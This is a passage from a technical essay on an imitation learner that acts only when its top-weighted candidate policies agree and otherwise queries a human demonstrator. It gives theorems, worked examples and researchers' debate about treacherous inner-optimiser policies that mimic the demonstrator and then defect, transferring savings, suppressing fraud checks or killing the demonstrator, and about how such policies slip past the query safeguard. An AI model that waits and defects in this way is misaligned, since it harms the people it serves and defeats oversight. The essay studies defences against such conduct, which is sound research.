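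In the payments example with α = 0.05, all three candidates are in the top set, because each one's share of the combined weight up to its own rank exceeds 0.05. The share is 1 for A, 0.3/0.9 (a third) for B and 0.1/1 (a tenth) for π^d. For each of the first nine invoices, the lowest probability that any candidate gives to paying is 1, so the learner pays without querying the demonstrator. At the tenth, π^d gives the transfer probability 0, and A and B give paying probability 0. The lowest probability of each action is therefore 0, and the query probability is 1. The demonstrator pays the invoice, an action to which A and B had given probability 0, so their weights fall to 0 and the weight of π^d rises to 1.

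Now take α = 0.2. B still qualifies with its third, but π^d doesn't qualify with its tenth. The top set is A and B, which agree completely, so the learner makes the transfer without asking anybody. This is worse than averaging, which left the firm a 10% chance. If α is above a third, B drops out too, and at α = 1 the agreement rule always follows the best candidate.

The top set stays small even if the class is infinite. The n-th ranked candidate can't weigh more than the average of the first n, so it has at most 1/n of their combined weight. With α = 0.05, the learner never consults more than 20 candidates. A smaller α lets in more, and the right choice depends on how much weight π^d is likely to have.

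When the demonstrator's actions vary, taking the minimum can make the learner act some of the time and ask the rest. In the earlier example, the travel agent had answered a client's Michelin-star question with three yeses and a no. Two values remained for her probability of saying yes, 2/3 with weight 0.8 and 1/3 with weight 0.2. With α = 0.05, both are in the top set. The lowest probability is 1/3 for yes and 1/3 for no, so the learner gives each answer a third of the time and asks her for the remaining third.

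If her true probability of yes is 2/3, the client hears yes with probability 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. Averaging would have come closer, at 0.6, and the best single candidate would have been exactly right. The agreement rule is meant to keep the learner from taking any action on its own more often than the demonstrator would, not to give the best estimate of what she does.

### The demonstrator's veto

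If π^d is in the top set, the minimum can't be higher than the probability π^d gives:

m(a | h) ≤ π^d(a | h).

Actions can also come about through a query, and then the demonstrator chooses them with her own probabilities. Adding the two routes together, the total probability of an action is at most

(1 + θ(h)) × π^d(a | h).

In the Michelin example, the client hears "no" with probability 4/9 instead of 1/3, an increase by a factor of 4/3, which is exactly 1 + θ. In the worst case, a single step doubles the probability of an action the demonstrator might take. If she would never take an action, its probability stays at zero, whatever the other candidates propose and however much weight they have. The theorems about the rule extend this inequality to many steps.

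Protection depends on the rule for choosing an action as well as on the class of candidates. In the payments example, the three candidates and their weights stay the same, but the firm keeps or loses its savings depending on the rule and on α. The protection comes from π^d, which can veto any action as long as π^d is in the top set.

Every other candidate in the top set, including the treacherous ones, can also veto an action, but a veto only makes the learner ask the demonstrator. A treacherous candidate that uses its veto to obstruct the learner risks losing weight, because the demonstrator's answer lowers the weight of any candidate that predicted something else.

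Subtler treachery makes this process slow. Suppose that from the tenth invoice on, A and B give the transfer a probability of only 1% and otherwise pay. A learner that averages the candidates' probabilities and never gets feedback makes the transfer with probability 0.9% per invoice, or about 60% over a hundred invoices. Under the agreement rule with π^d in the top set, the transfer has probability 0, and the learner queries the demonstrator on 1% of invoices. Each time, the demonstrator pays, which multiplies the odds of A and B against π^d by 0.99. Halving those odds takes about 69 queries, spread over some 6,900 invoices. A and B therefore remain in the top set for a long time, but they can't cause the transfer while π^d is also there.

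The outcome also depends on whether the treacherous candidates defect at the same time. With α = 0.2, the firm lost its savings, but it keeps them if B waits until the twentieth invoice. At the tenth, π^d is still outside the top set, but A and B now disagree, so the learner queries. The demonstrator pays the invoice, which eliminates A and leaves weights of 0.75 for B and 0.25 for π^d. A weight of 0.25 is enough to put π^d in the top set, so its disagreement with B at the twentieth invoice triggers another query. A builder can't count on B waiting, because the treacherous candidates may all identify the same best moment to defect.

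A candidate that always acts as the demonstrator would is never removed, but this does no harm, even if its goals are terrible. However, a candidate that will first deviate at the millionth invoice behaves the same way until then, so a long period without queries doesn't show that the top set is free of treacherous policies.

### Earlier learners that ask

The idea of answering only where the surviving hypotheses agree is older than the worry about inner optimisers. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either predict accurately or say "I don't know". A single inaccurate prediction makes a run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also be bounded. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee holds even when the learner's own behaviour influences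 what it sees next, a property that imitation also needs.

The simplest general method Li and colleagues give keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. If these hypotheses all give the same answer, the learner outputs it. Otherwise the learner outputs "I don't know", sees the right answer and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses outputs it at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them, and the owner wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner says "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings. An owner who memorised the outcome for every guest list might have to say it on 1,024.

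A learner that may guess can learn a rule of the form "true if all of these conditions hold" over n yes-or-no variables with at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong can need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times to learn the same rule. For 40 variables, that is about a million admissions of ignorance, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that may guess.

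In the payments example, this method would query at the tenth invoice whatever the weights were, because it queries whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree. It doesn't work for a class as rich as all programs, because at every step some program that has fitted perfectly so far now predicts something different, so the learner would query for ever. The method also needs answers without noise. The travel agent's varying answers rarely eliminate a candidate, and learning even one unknown probability to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 185 observations by the bound that Li and colleagues give. The agreement rule uses α to deal with the endless queries, and deals with noise by comparing probabilities instead of single predictions.

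Vanessa Kosoy extended asking for help to reinforcement learners in settings where a mistake can be permanent. The basic difficulty is what she calls a trap. Suppose that in one world, action *a* earns reward forever and action *b* leads to a state with no reward and no exit, while in another world the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely find out by trying an action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) therefore lets the agent delegate any action to an advisor who never enters traps and has at least some small probability of taking the best action.

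Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the world and the advisor. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action, and if so, it delegates to the advisor. It permanently discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η. If N hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the chance of ever discarding the true one is at most η(N − 1).

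This is very close to the agreement rule, but two differences show what Cohen and colleagues added. An action fails Kosoy's test only if the advisor's probability of taking it is exactly zero. If the advisor takes an action once in a billion steps, the action passes, and the agent may then take it every time. This isn't fatal in her setting, because she assumes the advisor never enters traps, but an imitator of a fallible person needs the finer limit that the minimum provides. Her agent also can't recover a discarded hypothesis, whereas under the agreement rule a candidate that drops out of the top set keeps its posterior weight and can come back, as π^d did when B waited.

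Kosoy had connected delegation with hostile hypotheses some years before, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The essay suggests that delegation should help to some extent against an adversary who controls part of the prior, because the agent approaches optimal behaviour whatever the prior is. How fast it does so depends on the prior, though, and the essay leaves open how much damage the adversary could do in the meantime. The essay covers general environments and any countable set of hypotheses, but it needs a strong assumption about how rational the advisor is. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, from October 2017, weakens that assumption but lets the agent observe the reward directly.

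The idea of taking the minimum comes from another reinforcement learner. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that adds world-models, most probable first, until they cover a chosen share of its belief, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among them. Suppose three world-models have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two predict a reward of 1 for an untried plan, and the third predicts 0. All three predict 0.5 for a familiar plan. The untried plan has the higher weighted average, 0.9. But an agent that covers 95% of its belief has to include all three models, so the untried plan's worst case is 0 and the agent picks the familiar one. At 80%, it stops after two models and picks the untried plan, whose worst case is now 1. As with α, the method depends on the set being large enough to include the true model.

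This agent also has a human or other trusted mentor, and it learns about the mentor only from the steps at which the mentor acted. It defers to the mentor when its estimate of the reward the mentor would earn exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, not when its world-models disagree. It makes that estimate using a world-model and a model of the mentor, both drawn at random from its beliefs. For Cohen and Hutter, pessimism makes the agent safe, and the agent needs a mentor because pessimism also makes it explore too little. Cohen and colleagues applied the worst case to the probabilities of actions instead of to rewards, so their imitator needs no reward or model of the world, and it queries when its candidate policies disagree.

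The learner can also protect the demonstrator's policy without requiring unanimity. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched a voting rule for the case of two actions and deterministic candidates. Suppose the builder knows that the treacherous candidates have a total prior weight of at most ε. The learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving candidates behind each action, and acts if one action leads by more than ε or has no opposition. Otherwise it queries. An action that leads by more than ε would still win if only the honest candidates voted.

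In the payments example, the treacherous candidates have a weight of 0.9. The transfer leads by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is less than 0.9, so the learner queries. The advantage of the voting rule is that, if honest candidates made up most of the class, the learner could act despite small dissenting groups that would force a query under unanimity. But π^d no longer has a veto of its own. The rule also assumes that whatever the honest candidates choose by majority is safe, and it needs a reliable upper limit on the total weight of the treacherous candidates, which Kosoy says is not easy to determine. If the builder set that limit at 0.5 in the payments example, the lead of 0.8 would exceed it and the learner would transfer the savings.

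## What is proved about acting only on agreement

While π^d is in the top set, the agreement rule makes no action more than 1 + θ(h) times as likely as the demonstrator would make it, where θ(h) is the query probability. This bound covers a single step, so it doesn't establish whether π^d stays in the top set or whether the product of the factors 1 + θ becomes very large over a long run. Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems on these two points, all of which assume that π^d is one of the candidates. The two about whole histories also assume fairness, meaning that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

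The theorems have explicit constants, so we can put numbers in. The running example has two possible actions, a prior weight w(π^d) of 0.1 and a threshold α of 0.001.

### The demonstrator's policy probably stays in the top set

The theorem that matters most for safety is also the simplest:

P(π^d is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α / w(π^d).

In the example this is 99%, and the 99% covers the whole run, however long it lasts.

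The proof tracks the inverse of the posterior weight, 1/w(π^d | h), which changes only when the demonstrator answers a query. In the travel agent's Michelin-star question, the weight is 0.8 on a yes-probability of 2/3 (the true value) and 0.2 on 1/3. The inverse of the true value's weight is therefore 1/0.8 = 1.25. It falls to 1.125 if the demonstrator says yes and rises to 1.5 if she says no. She says yes with probability 2/3, so the average after her answer is 2/3 × 1.125 + 1/3 × 1.5 = 1.25, the same as before.

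In general, the inverse of the weight on the demonstrator's policy does not rise in expectation. Let π^d(a) be the probability that the demonstrator gives answer a, and let M(a) be the weighted average of the probabilities the candidates give it. If she gives that answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse weight by M(a)/π^d(a). The expected multiplier is therefore the sum of M(a) over the answers she might give, which is at most 1.

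If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever climbs from x to y is at most x/y. In the example, the inverse of π^d's weight starts at 10 and would have to reach 1,000 for the weight to fall to α, so the probability that this ever happens is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. Any candidate with a weight above α is in the top set, because the weights it is compared with add up to at most 1.

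The argument holds whatever the other candidates are, even if they are all planners that know exactly how the learner works. Their disagreement can influence when the learner queries, but this is like choosing when to bet in a fair game, which doesn't improve the odds.

The theorem guarantees nothing when α is at least w(π^d). In the payments example with α = 0.2, the formula gives 1 − 0.2/0.1 = −1.

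### Queries become rare, eventually

Let K be the number of possible actions. The expected sum of the cubes of all the query probabilities, over an endless run, has a finite bound:

E[Σ θ(h_k)³] ≤ S, where S = K × (24/w(π^d) + 12) / α³.

An infinite sum of probabilities cubed can be finite only if the probabilities shrink towards zero, so queries must become rarer, but they need not stop. If the query probability at step k were 1/√k, the cubes of these probabilities would sum to less than 3 over infinitely many steps, yet the learner would make about 2,000 queries in the first million.

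Cohen and colleagues reach this bound by way of ordinary prediction, where the learner sees the right answer at every step.

1. **Mix the leading candidates.** Average the top n candidates by weight, for any fixed n. Over the whole run, the expected squared errors of this mixture add up to at most 6/w + 3, where w is the prior weight of the truth. The reason is that the best n candidates together always account for the data at least as well as the truth does alone, after allowing for its prior weight. Each bad prediction uses up some of a limited allowance. Changes in which candidates are in the top n use up some more, and this part can cost as much as 1/w.
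2. **Separate out each candidate.** The n-th candidate's prediction can be recovered by comparing the mixture of the top n with the mixture of the top n − 1. If the candidate supplies only a small share of the mixture, its errors can be much larger than the mixture's. A member of the top set has a share of at least α, so its squared errors can be larger by a factor of about 1/α². There are at most 1/α members, which brings the factor to 1/α³.
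3. **Add up the actions.** The probability left over after taking minimums is a sum of K gaps, one for each action. Its square is at most K times the sum of their squares, which is where K comes from.
4. **Allow for missing answers.** The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries, which happens with probability θ. The bound on θ² therefore becomes a bound on θ × θ².

(In step 1, the proof's own expression comes to 63.7 when w = 0.1, slightly above the stated 63. The slip makes no difference to any of the magnitudes here.)

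In the example, S = 2 × 252 × 10⁹, or about 5 × 10¹¹. Since θ is never above 1, the sum of its cubes over the first t steps can't exceed t, so the theorem adds nothing until about 5 × 10¹¹ steps have passed, or 16,000 years at one action per second. Cohen and colleagues call their route to the bound circuitous and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

The bound on queries holds whether or not π^d is in the top set. In the unlucky 1% of runs, the learner may have dropped π^d, but it will still query less and less. So a builder can't conclude from seeing few queries that the demonstrator's veto is in place.

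### From single steps to whole histories

Rare queries also mean accurate imitation, provided π^d stays in the top set. The lowest probability m(a | h) is then at or below π^d(a | h) for every action. The gaps between them add up to exactly the probability left over, θ(h). In the Michelin example, the total gap and the query probability are both 1/3. The convergence theorem follows at once:

E[Σ (Σ |m(a | h_k) − π^d(a | h_k)|)³ | π^d never leaves the top set] ≤ S / (1 − α/w(π^d)).

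The inner sum runs over actions and the outer one over steps. Dividing by 0.99 raises the bound in the example by about 1%.

For whole histories, the proof applies the single-step inequality again and again:

π^i(a | h) ≤ (1 + θ(h)) × π^d(a | h),

where π^i is the imitator's policy. Under fairness the world's own probabilities cancel, and only the factors 1 + θ remain. If the query probabilities at three successive steps are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, no course of events over those steps is more than 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.98 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

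The fourth theorem measures the distance between the two processes by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the histories the imitator produces, and average the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under the imitator than under the demonstrator. Each step adds at most log(1 + θ), which is less than θ, and the expected sum of the θ's is simply the expected number of queries. The bound on the cubes limits that number to (S t²)^(1/3) in t steps. After an adjustment for the chance that π^d drops out, the result is

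KL_t ≤ (S t²)^(1/3) / (1 − α/w(π^d))² − log(1 − α/w(π^d)).

The divergence therefore grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step goes to zero, but the total may grow without limit. When Christiano asked under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* how much data would bring the total down to a given small value, Cohen answered that his bound never approaches zero. A long enough record could therefore reveal which of the two had been acting.

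### Unlikely events and the size of the bound

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee about events because earlier theory limits the imitator's expected loss instead. That theory covers environments that restart and assumes that no single loss exceeds some maximum. They cite Ross and Bagnell (2010), who show that if a classifier errs at rate ε in the situations the demonstrator meets, an imitator that uses it for T steps has an error rate of at most T²ε in the situations it meets itself. Under a capped loss, a rise in the probability of some event from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from a billionth to 1%. The second rise is usually much worse, because people take care to keep devastating events very rare.

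Their last theorem concerns any set of t-step histories, which one can think of as the bad ones. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator, acting alone, produces one of them. Let q be the probability that the imitator does so while π^d stays in the top set. With Z = t²S/(27p), the theorem is

q ≤ t²S / [log Z − 3 log log(1 + Z^(1/3))]³.

It comes from an inequality in the proof that is easier to read:

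p ≥ q × exp(−(t²S/q)^(1/3)).

As p goes to zero, q must too, but the proof only guarantees a rate of about 1/(log 1/p)³. This is because the limit on queries is an average over all runs, and the bad event may occur in only the runs where the learner queries most. If the event has probability q, the expected sum of cubes given that it happens can be as high as S/q.

Over 1,000 steps in the running example, t²S is about 5 × 10¹⁷, and its cube root is about 795,800. The bound on q falls below 1 only when p is smaller than e^(−795,800), or roughly 10^(−345,600). For an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator, the theorem's bound on the imitator's probability is about 4 × 10¹², which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1.

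Over 1,000 steps, simple multiplication gives a far better bound than the published theorem. Each factor 1 + θ is at most 2, so q is at most 2^1000 × p, which is informative once p is below about 10^(−301). The theorem's bound becomes tighter than this one only after about 1.5 × 10¹² steps. The theorem is useful in the limit, because it proves that the imitator's advantage for any event grows more slowly than a constant factor per step.

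### Why some unlikely events can become likely

A better proof might remove the problem by showing that an event's one-in-a-million chance stays close to that figure. In the discussion, Christiano asked for a similar guarantee, that the probability of catastrophe be at most (1 + ε) times the demonstrator's own. Cohen thought this approach could achieve that but hadn't proved it, and he was 75% confident that the fault lay in the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

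A small example suggests that the algorithm is partly at fault. The demonstrator who handles a firm's payments sends one invoice in a hundred, picked at random, for a fraud check and pays the rest. The class contains π^d with weight 0.1 and a treacherous policy with weight 0.9 that pays every invoice. Both are in the top set, and between them the lowest probability of paying is 0.99 and the lowest probability of a check is 0. The learner therefore pays 99% of the time and queries the demonstrator 1% of the time. The demonstrator orders a check in one query out of a hundred, so the firm now checks one invoice in 10,000.

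The first check eliminates the treacherous policy, but it may not happen for a long time. The chance of getting through 1,000 invoices without a check is 0.99^1000, about 4 in 100,000, with the demonstrator and 0.9999^1000, about 90%, with the imitator. The second chance is 1.01^1000 times the first, so the single-step inequality is exact here and no proof could tighten it. If the demonstrator checks one invoice in a thousand and the run lasts for a million, the chance of no check is 3 × 10^(−435) with the demonstrator and 37% with the imitator.

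Therefore, no fixed multiple of p can bound q for every event and every length of run. Lowering α wouldn't help, because π^d is already in the top set. A better proof might still make S much smaller. But any member of the top set can block a rare precaution, and the learner then queries only as often as the demonstrator would have taken that precaution.

Harm that requires a particular action is much easier to limit. Suppose that in every situation, including odd ones the imitator might bring about, the demonstrator would transfer the firm's savings with probability at most 10^(−9). While π^d is in the top set, the imitator's probability of doing so is at most 2 × 10^(−9) at each step. Summed over 1,000 steps, the chance of a transfer is at most 2 × 10^(−6). In the running example, the possibility that π^d has left the top set adds at most 1 percentage point to this chance.

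The guarantee is strongest for events the demonstrator would never cause. If p is zero, so is q, for any number of steps and any value of S. The only remaining risk is that π^d drops out of the top set, so in the example the chance that such an event ever happens is at most 1%. This result needs only the veto and the theorem about the top set. The agreement rule is much better at keeping the imitator to things the demonstrator might do than at matching how often she does them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) later makes a related distinction for reinforcement learning, and proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

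### The travel-agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on the travel agency with its 531,441 candidates. At each step the first client needs a restaurant with probability 1/4 and each of the other two with probability 1/16. Otherwise nobody needs one, and every candidate takes a null action. The 17 possible actions are this null action and the 16 possible sets of answers.

A client quits when they have strong evidence that somebody is getting their tastes wrong, meaning that some other set of four probabilities makes all the recommendations so far more than 100 times as likely as the right set does.

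The threshold was α = 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, each with a different random seed, the imitator queried the demonstrator 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. Clients ask for a restaurant at three steps in eight, or about 12,300 times per run, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of requests.

The low threshold makes the imitator very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading candidate gave a probability of 0.222 to one set of answers for the second client. Another candidate, by then about four million times less likely than the leading one, gave the same answers 0.111. That candidate was still in the top set, so the imitator used the lower probability, 0.111.

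If the prior is uniform, the bound on the sum of cubes is 17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10⁴², or about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The expected sum of cubes can't exceed the expected number of queries, which was around 487 in these runs, so the bound is too high by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷ unless an astronomical number of queries come after step 32,768. The theorem about the top set gives a far more useful bound. With the same prior, the chance that π^d ever drops out of that set is at most 531,441 × 10^(−14), or about 5 in a billion. That is enough to protect the client who insists on Michelin stars, because the demonstrator never sends her to a restaurant without one.

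The evidence on the subtler reasons to quit is the 20 runs themselves. They show that the rule can work with few queries when the candidates are simple and one of them is exactly right. They don't test it against treachery, because none of these candidates can plan or wait for an opportunity.

### Which meaning of "exclude" is proved

The theorems establish meaning (c) with high probability. An inner optimiser may be present, but it can't cause events that the demonstrator would not. For events she would never cause, this holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w(π^d). For events she is unlikely to cause, the protection depends on the kind of event, and the general bound is too loose to be useful for runs of realistic length.

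The proofs don't establish (a), since they don't depend on how a candidate works internally, and Π may contain many planners. They also don't establish (b), because the policy that never orders a fraud check has 90% of the weight, influences every decision through its veto, and survives for 10,000 invoices on average.

Readers of the original post disagreed about how much this achieves. Rohin Shah, whose reply had led Hubinger to withdraw his objection, wrote that the algorithm prevents a treacherous turn "with some probability", which he counted as something like a solution. But he agreed with Hubinger that it mostly does not address what makes inner alignment risky in practice. The abstract of the published version also limits its claim, calling the imitator only relatively "safe", and only if the events in question count as dangerous.

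Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses, which are that the candidate class must include the truth and that someone must choose α well. Choosing α requires an estimate of w(π^d), and they can offer no general guidance on how to make one. They also regret how fast the bounds grow as w(π^d) shrinks. Because α must be smaller than w(π^d), the product of 1/α³ and 1/w(π^d) grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(π^d). They say they may have missed a stronger result.

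On the first weakness, the paper concedes that no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly. None of its five theorems covers a class that contains only a close approximation to π^d. The paper calls it plausible that if the best approximation rarely produces certain bad events, the imitator will too, but leaves this to later research.

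## Setting the threshold and counting the queries

The agreement rule protects against treacherous policies only if π^d stays in the top set, so Cohen and colleagues recommend a threshold α a few orders of magnitude below the weight of π^d. But a smaller α lets more candidates block the learner, and every block takes up the demonstrator's time. The builder has to make this trade-off without knowing the weight of π^d.

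### Ten billion candidates

Koen Holtman, the commenter who proposed a class made up entirely of optimisers, later gave numbers for his example in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. His example has 10¹⁰ candidates with equal prior weights, each with its own reward function. All of them except π^d choose the action that kills the demonstrator at the same moment.

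Until then the candidates have acted identically, so their weights are still equal, and the n-th in the ranking has 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. With α = 10^(−4), the top set therefore holds 10,000 candidates. The rule breaks ties arbitrarily, so π^d has one chance in a million of being among them. So the 10,000 almost certainly agree, and the learner kills the demonstrator without querying. With α = 10^(−11), the top set holds all ten billion candidates. π^d disagrees with the rest at the fatal step, so the learner queries, and the demonstrator's answer eliminates every candidate except π^d.

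Cohen accepted the thought experiment as reasonable. Holtman's worry that π^d would drop out came partly from the claim in the paper's abstract that queries rapidly become rare. Cohen answered that queries become rare but stay well timed. If the treacherous candidates wait for a long time, he said, the learner needs no queries for a long time, and it queries as soon as they defect. After working through the case of α = 10^(−11), Holtman agreed that the method provably solves the inner alignment problem, at least for some meanings of the term, when α < 1/|Π|, where |Π| is the number of candidates. He could also imagine set-ups in which such a low threshold would still let the learner become independent reasonably fast.

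Holtman's condition works only when the candidates have equal weights. In general, α has to be below w(π^d), however many candidates there are. His demonstrator is deterministic, so π^d predicts every answer with certainty and its weight can't fall. If the demonstrator's actions vary, π^d can lose weight, so α needs to be lower still. For ten billion equally weighted models of such a person, the theorem on the top set gives π^d a 90% chance of never dropping out with α = 10^(−11), and a 99% chance with α = 10^(−12).

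A builder might still choose α = 10^(−4) to reduce the number of queries. π^d then needs a larger prior weight than the treacherous candidates. Holtman doubted that a preference for short programs would ensure this, because many reward functions are shorter than the demonstrator's. Cohen replied that such candidates lose their weight once they are wrong, but this helps little if their first error kills the person who answers the queries. In a simpler problem from Holtman's own work, random exploration makes the unwanted models much longer than the wanted ones in any encoding, but he saw no immediate way to extend this method to treacherous policies.

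### When each defection needs its own query

A single query is enough in Holtman's class because the treacherous candidates all defect together. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano described a case that needs N queries. N candidates of equal weight face N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. At one decision, all N − 1 bad candidates propose the same catastrophic action and only π^d disagrees. At each of the other decisions, a different bad candidate proposes a wrong action and all the rest propose the right one. Because one candidate disagrees with all the others at every decision, the learner can't tell which decision is the catastrophic one and has to query every time.

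An ordinary query removes one candidate, and the query at the fatal decision removes all the remaining bad candidates. The learner makes N − 1 queries if the fatal decision comes last, and about N/2 on average if it is equally likely to come at any point.

A learner that averages the candidates by weight would make at most about log N errors if it saw every right answer, but one of those errors is probably the catastrophe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) restates the classic form of this limit. When a predictor uses the universal prior on a deterministic computable binary sequence, its number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. A program's weight is 2 to the minus its length, so its length is the logarithm of 1 over its weight.

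For a model of a person, 1/w(π^d) is enormously larger than its logarithm. Christiano guessed that the correct model's weight is less than 2^(−10^14). The logarithm would then be more than 10¹⁴, which is large, but making 2^(10^14) queries would be impossible. Cohen agreed that the number of queries can't grow more slowly than 1/w(π^d) in the worst case, and said the bound he had proved was worse. But he found it preposterous to expect real candidates to err one at a time.

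### Counting votes by weight

Vanessa Kosoy proposed her voting rule in response to Christiano's case. Under the rule, an action needs either a lead of more than ε or no opposition. The rule requires both ε, an upper limit on the total prior weight of the malign candidates, and δ, a lower limit on the prior weight of π^d. At the start, the learner discards every candidate whose prior weight is below δ.

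To count the queries, let p be the combined prior weight of the candidates that have survived so far. The learner queries only if the two camps differ by at most ε. As long as p is much larger than ε, each camp has nearly half of p, so the demonstrator's answer removes nearly half of it, whichever camp was wrong. After about log₂(1/ε) queries of this kind, p is down to roughly the size of ε. From then on a query may remove only one candidate, but every candidate weighs at least δ, so only about ε/δ remain. The total is of the order of

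log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Suppose the malign candidates together weigh at most 2^(−20), about one in a million, and π^d weighs at least 2^(−30), about one in a billion. The halving takes about 20 queries and the remainder about 2^10, or 1,024. A rule that required unanimity might need a billion queries, because that many candidates of weight δ could fit in the class. If π^d may instead weigh as little as 2^(−120), ε/δ is 2^100 and the remainder takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ queries, or 4 × 10²² years at one query per second.

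The vote gains nothing in Christiano's own case, where every candidate except one is malign and ε/δ is N − 1.

Kosoy wanted a formal justification for assuming that a learner restricted to non-malign candidates is safe. Earlier in the discussion, she had given a reason to doubt this assumption, which is that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless candidate. She also assumed that a query can never turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour, but said this should be questioned. Christiano replied by asking what happens if many aligned systems all stop at once to wait for instructions.

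Christiano accepted that the sketch settles the number of queries for Bayesian learners and deterministic people. For people whose actions vary, he expected on the order of (ε/δ)² queries, or about a million in the first example, because a treacherous candidate could shift the probabilities slightly instead of defecting outright. Cohen was less sure that the argument extends easily to this case, because query probabilities can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity, which can't happen if each is exactly 0 or 1.

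### Watching the demonstrator first

The agreement rule's dependence on w(π^d) seems less of a problem if the learner first watches the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator choose the first N actions and treating the posterior weights at that point as the new prior. If candidates holding half the weight confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the weight of π^d doubles every time, and ten demonstrations raise it from 1/1,024 to nearly 1. Progress is much slower if the candidates disagree with π^d one at a time, because each demonstration rules out only one. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, 500 demonstrations would then raise the weight of π^d only from 1/1,000 to 1/500.

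Cohen expected the good case, at least at first. If the learner's first observation were a particular paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the candidates with more weight than the truth to have predicted something else. Christiano objected that a theorem about the number of queries is much less useful if the argument depends mainly on an unproved expectation like this. Cohen agreed, but suspected that formalising the expectation might just mean restating it in mathematics and calling it "Assumption 2".

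For a class of programs, initial training is nearly necessary, because the class contains edited copies of π^d that defect at a chosen step. A copy with 300 extra bits has 2^(−300) of the weight of π^d until it defects. Suppose the prior weight of π^d is 2^(−10^14) and the builder sets α slightly lower. Once the evidence has moved most of the weight to π^d, a copy that defects at the current step still has a weight of about 2^(−300), far more than α, so it is in the top set and forces a query. Another copy does the same at the next step, so the learner would query at every step for longer than anyone could wait. This is compatible with the theorem that queries become rare, because the limit in that theorem would be above 2^(4 × 10^14).

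A usable α must therefore be below the weight of π^d and above the weight of its edited copies. No fixed α can be both if π^d starts with a weight below 2^(−300). If training first raises the weight of π^d to 0.001, α = 10^(−5) keeps it in the top set with probability 99% and leaves the copies far outside. Kosoy's rule instead avoids this difficulty by applying δ to prior weights, which don't change, so a δ close to the prior weight of π^d excludes the copies for good.

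Raising the weight on π^d from 2^(−10^14) to near 1 takes 10^14 bits of evidence. If the demonstrator's actions supplied ten bits per second, collecting that much evidence would take about 300,000 years, so the builder would also need other data about people.

Training can't separate π^d from treacherous candidates that haven't yet defected. Let δ and ε now be the exact prior weights of π^d and of the treacherous candidates that keep matching it. However long training goes on, the weight of π^d can't rise above δ/(δ + ε). This limit is about 0.001 if ε/δ is 2^10 and about 8 × 10^(−31) if it is 2^100, and α has to be smaller still. The ratio ε/δ thus limits the agreement rule as well as the vote. Even at a ratio of 2^10, with two actions and α = 2^(−17), the proved bound on the sum of the cubed query probabilities is about 10²⁰, compared with the thousand or so queries in Kosoy's sketch.

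### Is the treacherous program longer?

Cohen thought ε/δ would probably be small. A treacherous policy has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when and how to defect. He argued that the part that works out the demonstrator's action is itself a policy and must be shorter than the whole. His best guess was therefore that an honest model needs fewer bits than a treacherous one.

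Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts if it generates that part instead of containing it. A model of a person might take a trillion bits to write out. If people are compressible, a much shorter program could compute that model and then run it. A treacherous reasoner might do this by starting from a few general principles and working out the model from the data.

The natural reply is to take the reasoning the treacherous candidate uses to compress the person and build an honest candidate from it. Christiano said that this step is the real difficulty, and the kind of problem he spends most of his time on. If it always worked, nobody would need a further solution to inner alignment, because one could use the shortest model. Cohen said his main view was that it does always work, and that he worked on inner alignment in case that view was wrong. Christiano thought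 the view clearly fails in the limit, where simple physical laws give rise to agents who take over. He thought it probably fails for smaller models too, but wanted someone to study that case more seriously.

They also disagreed about how close the two lengths are likely to be. For models of a trillion bits, Christiano thought it wouldn't be surprising if an honest model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. That is one ten-billionth of the length, but it makes the treacherous model 2^100 times as heavy. Cohen pointed out that a candidate's weight doesn't in itself increase the number of queries, since one query stops its defection however heavy it is. Christiano replied that a treacherous program 100 bits shorter than π^d has around 2^100 variants no longer than π^d, because the spare bits can hold anything. If those bits specify when to defect, each variant might need its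 own query.

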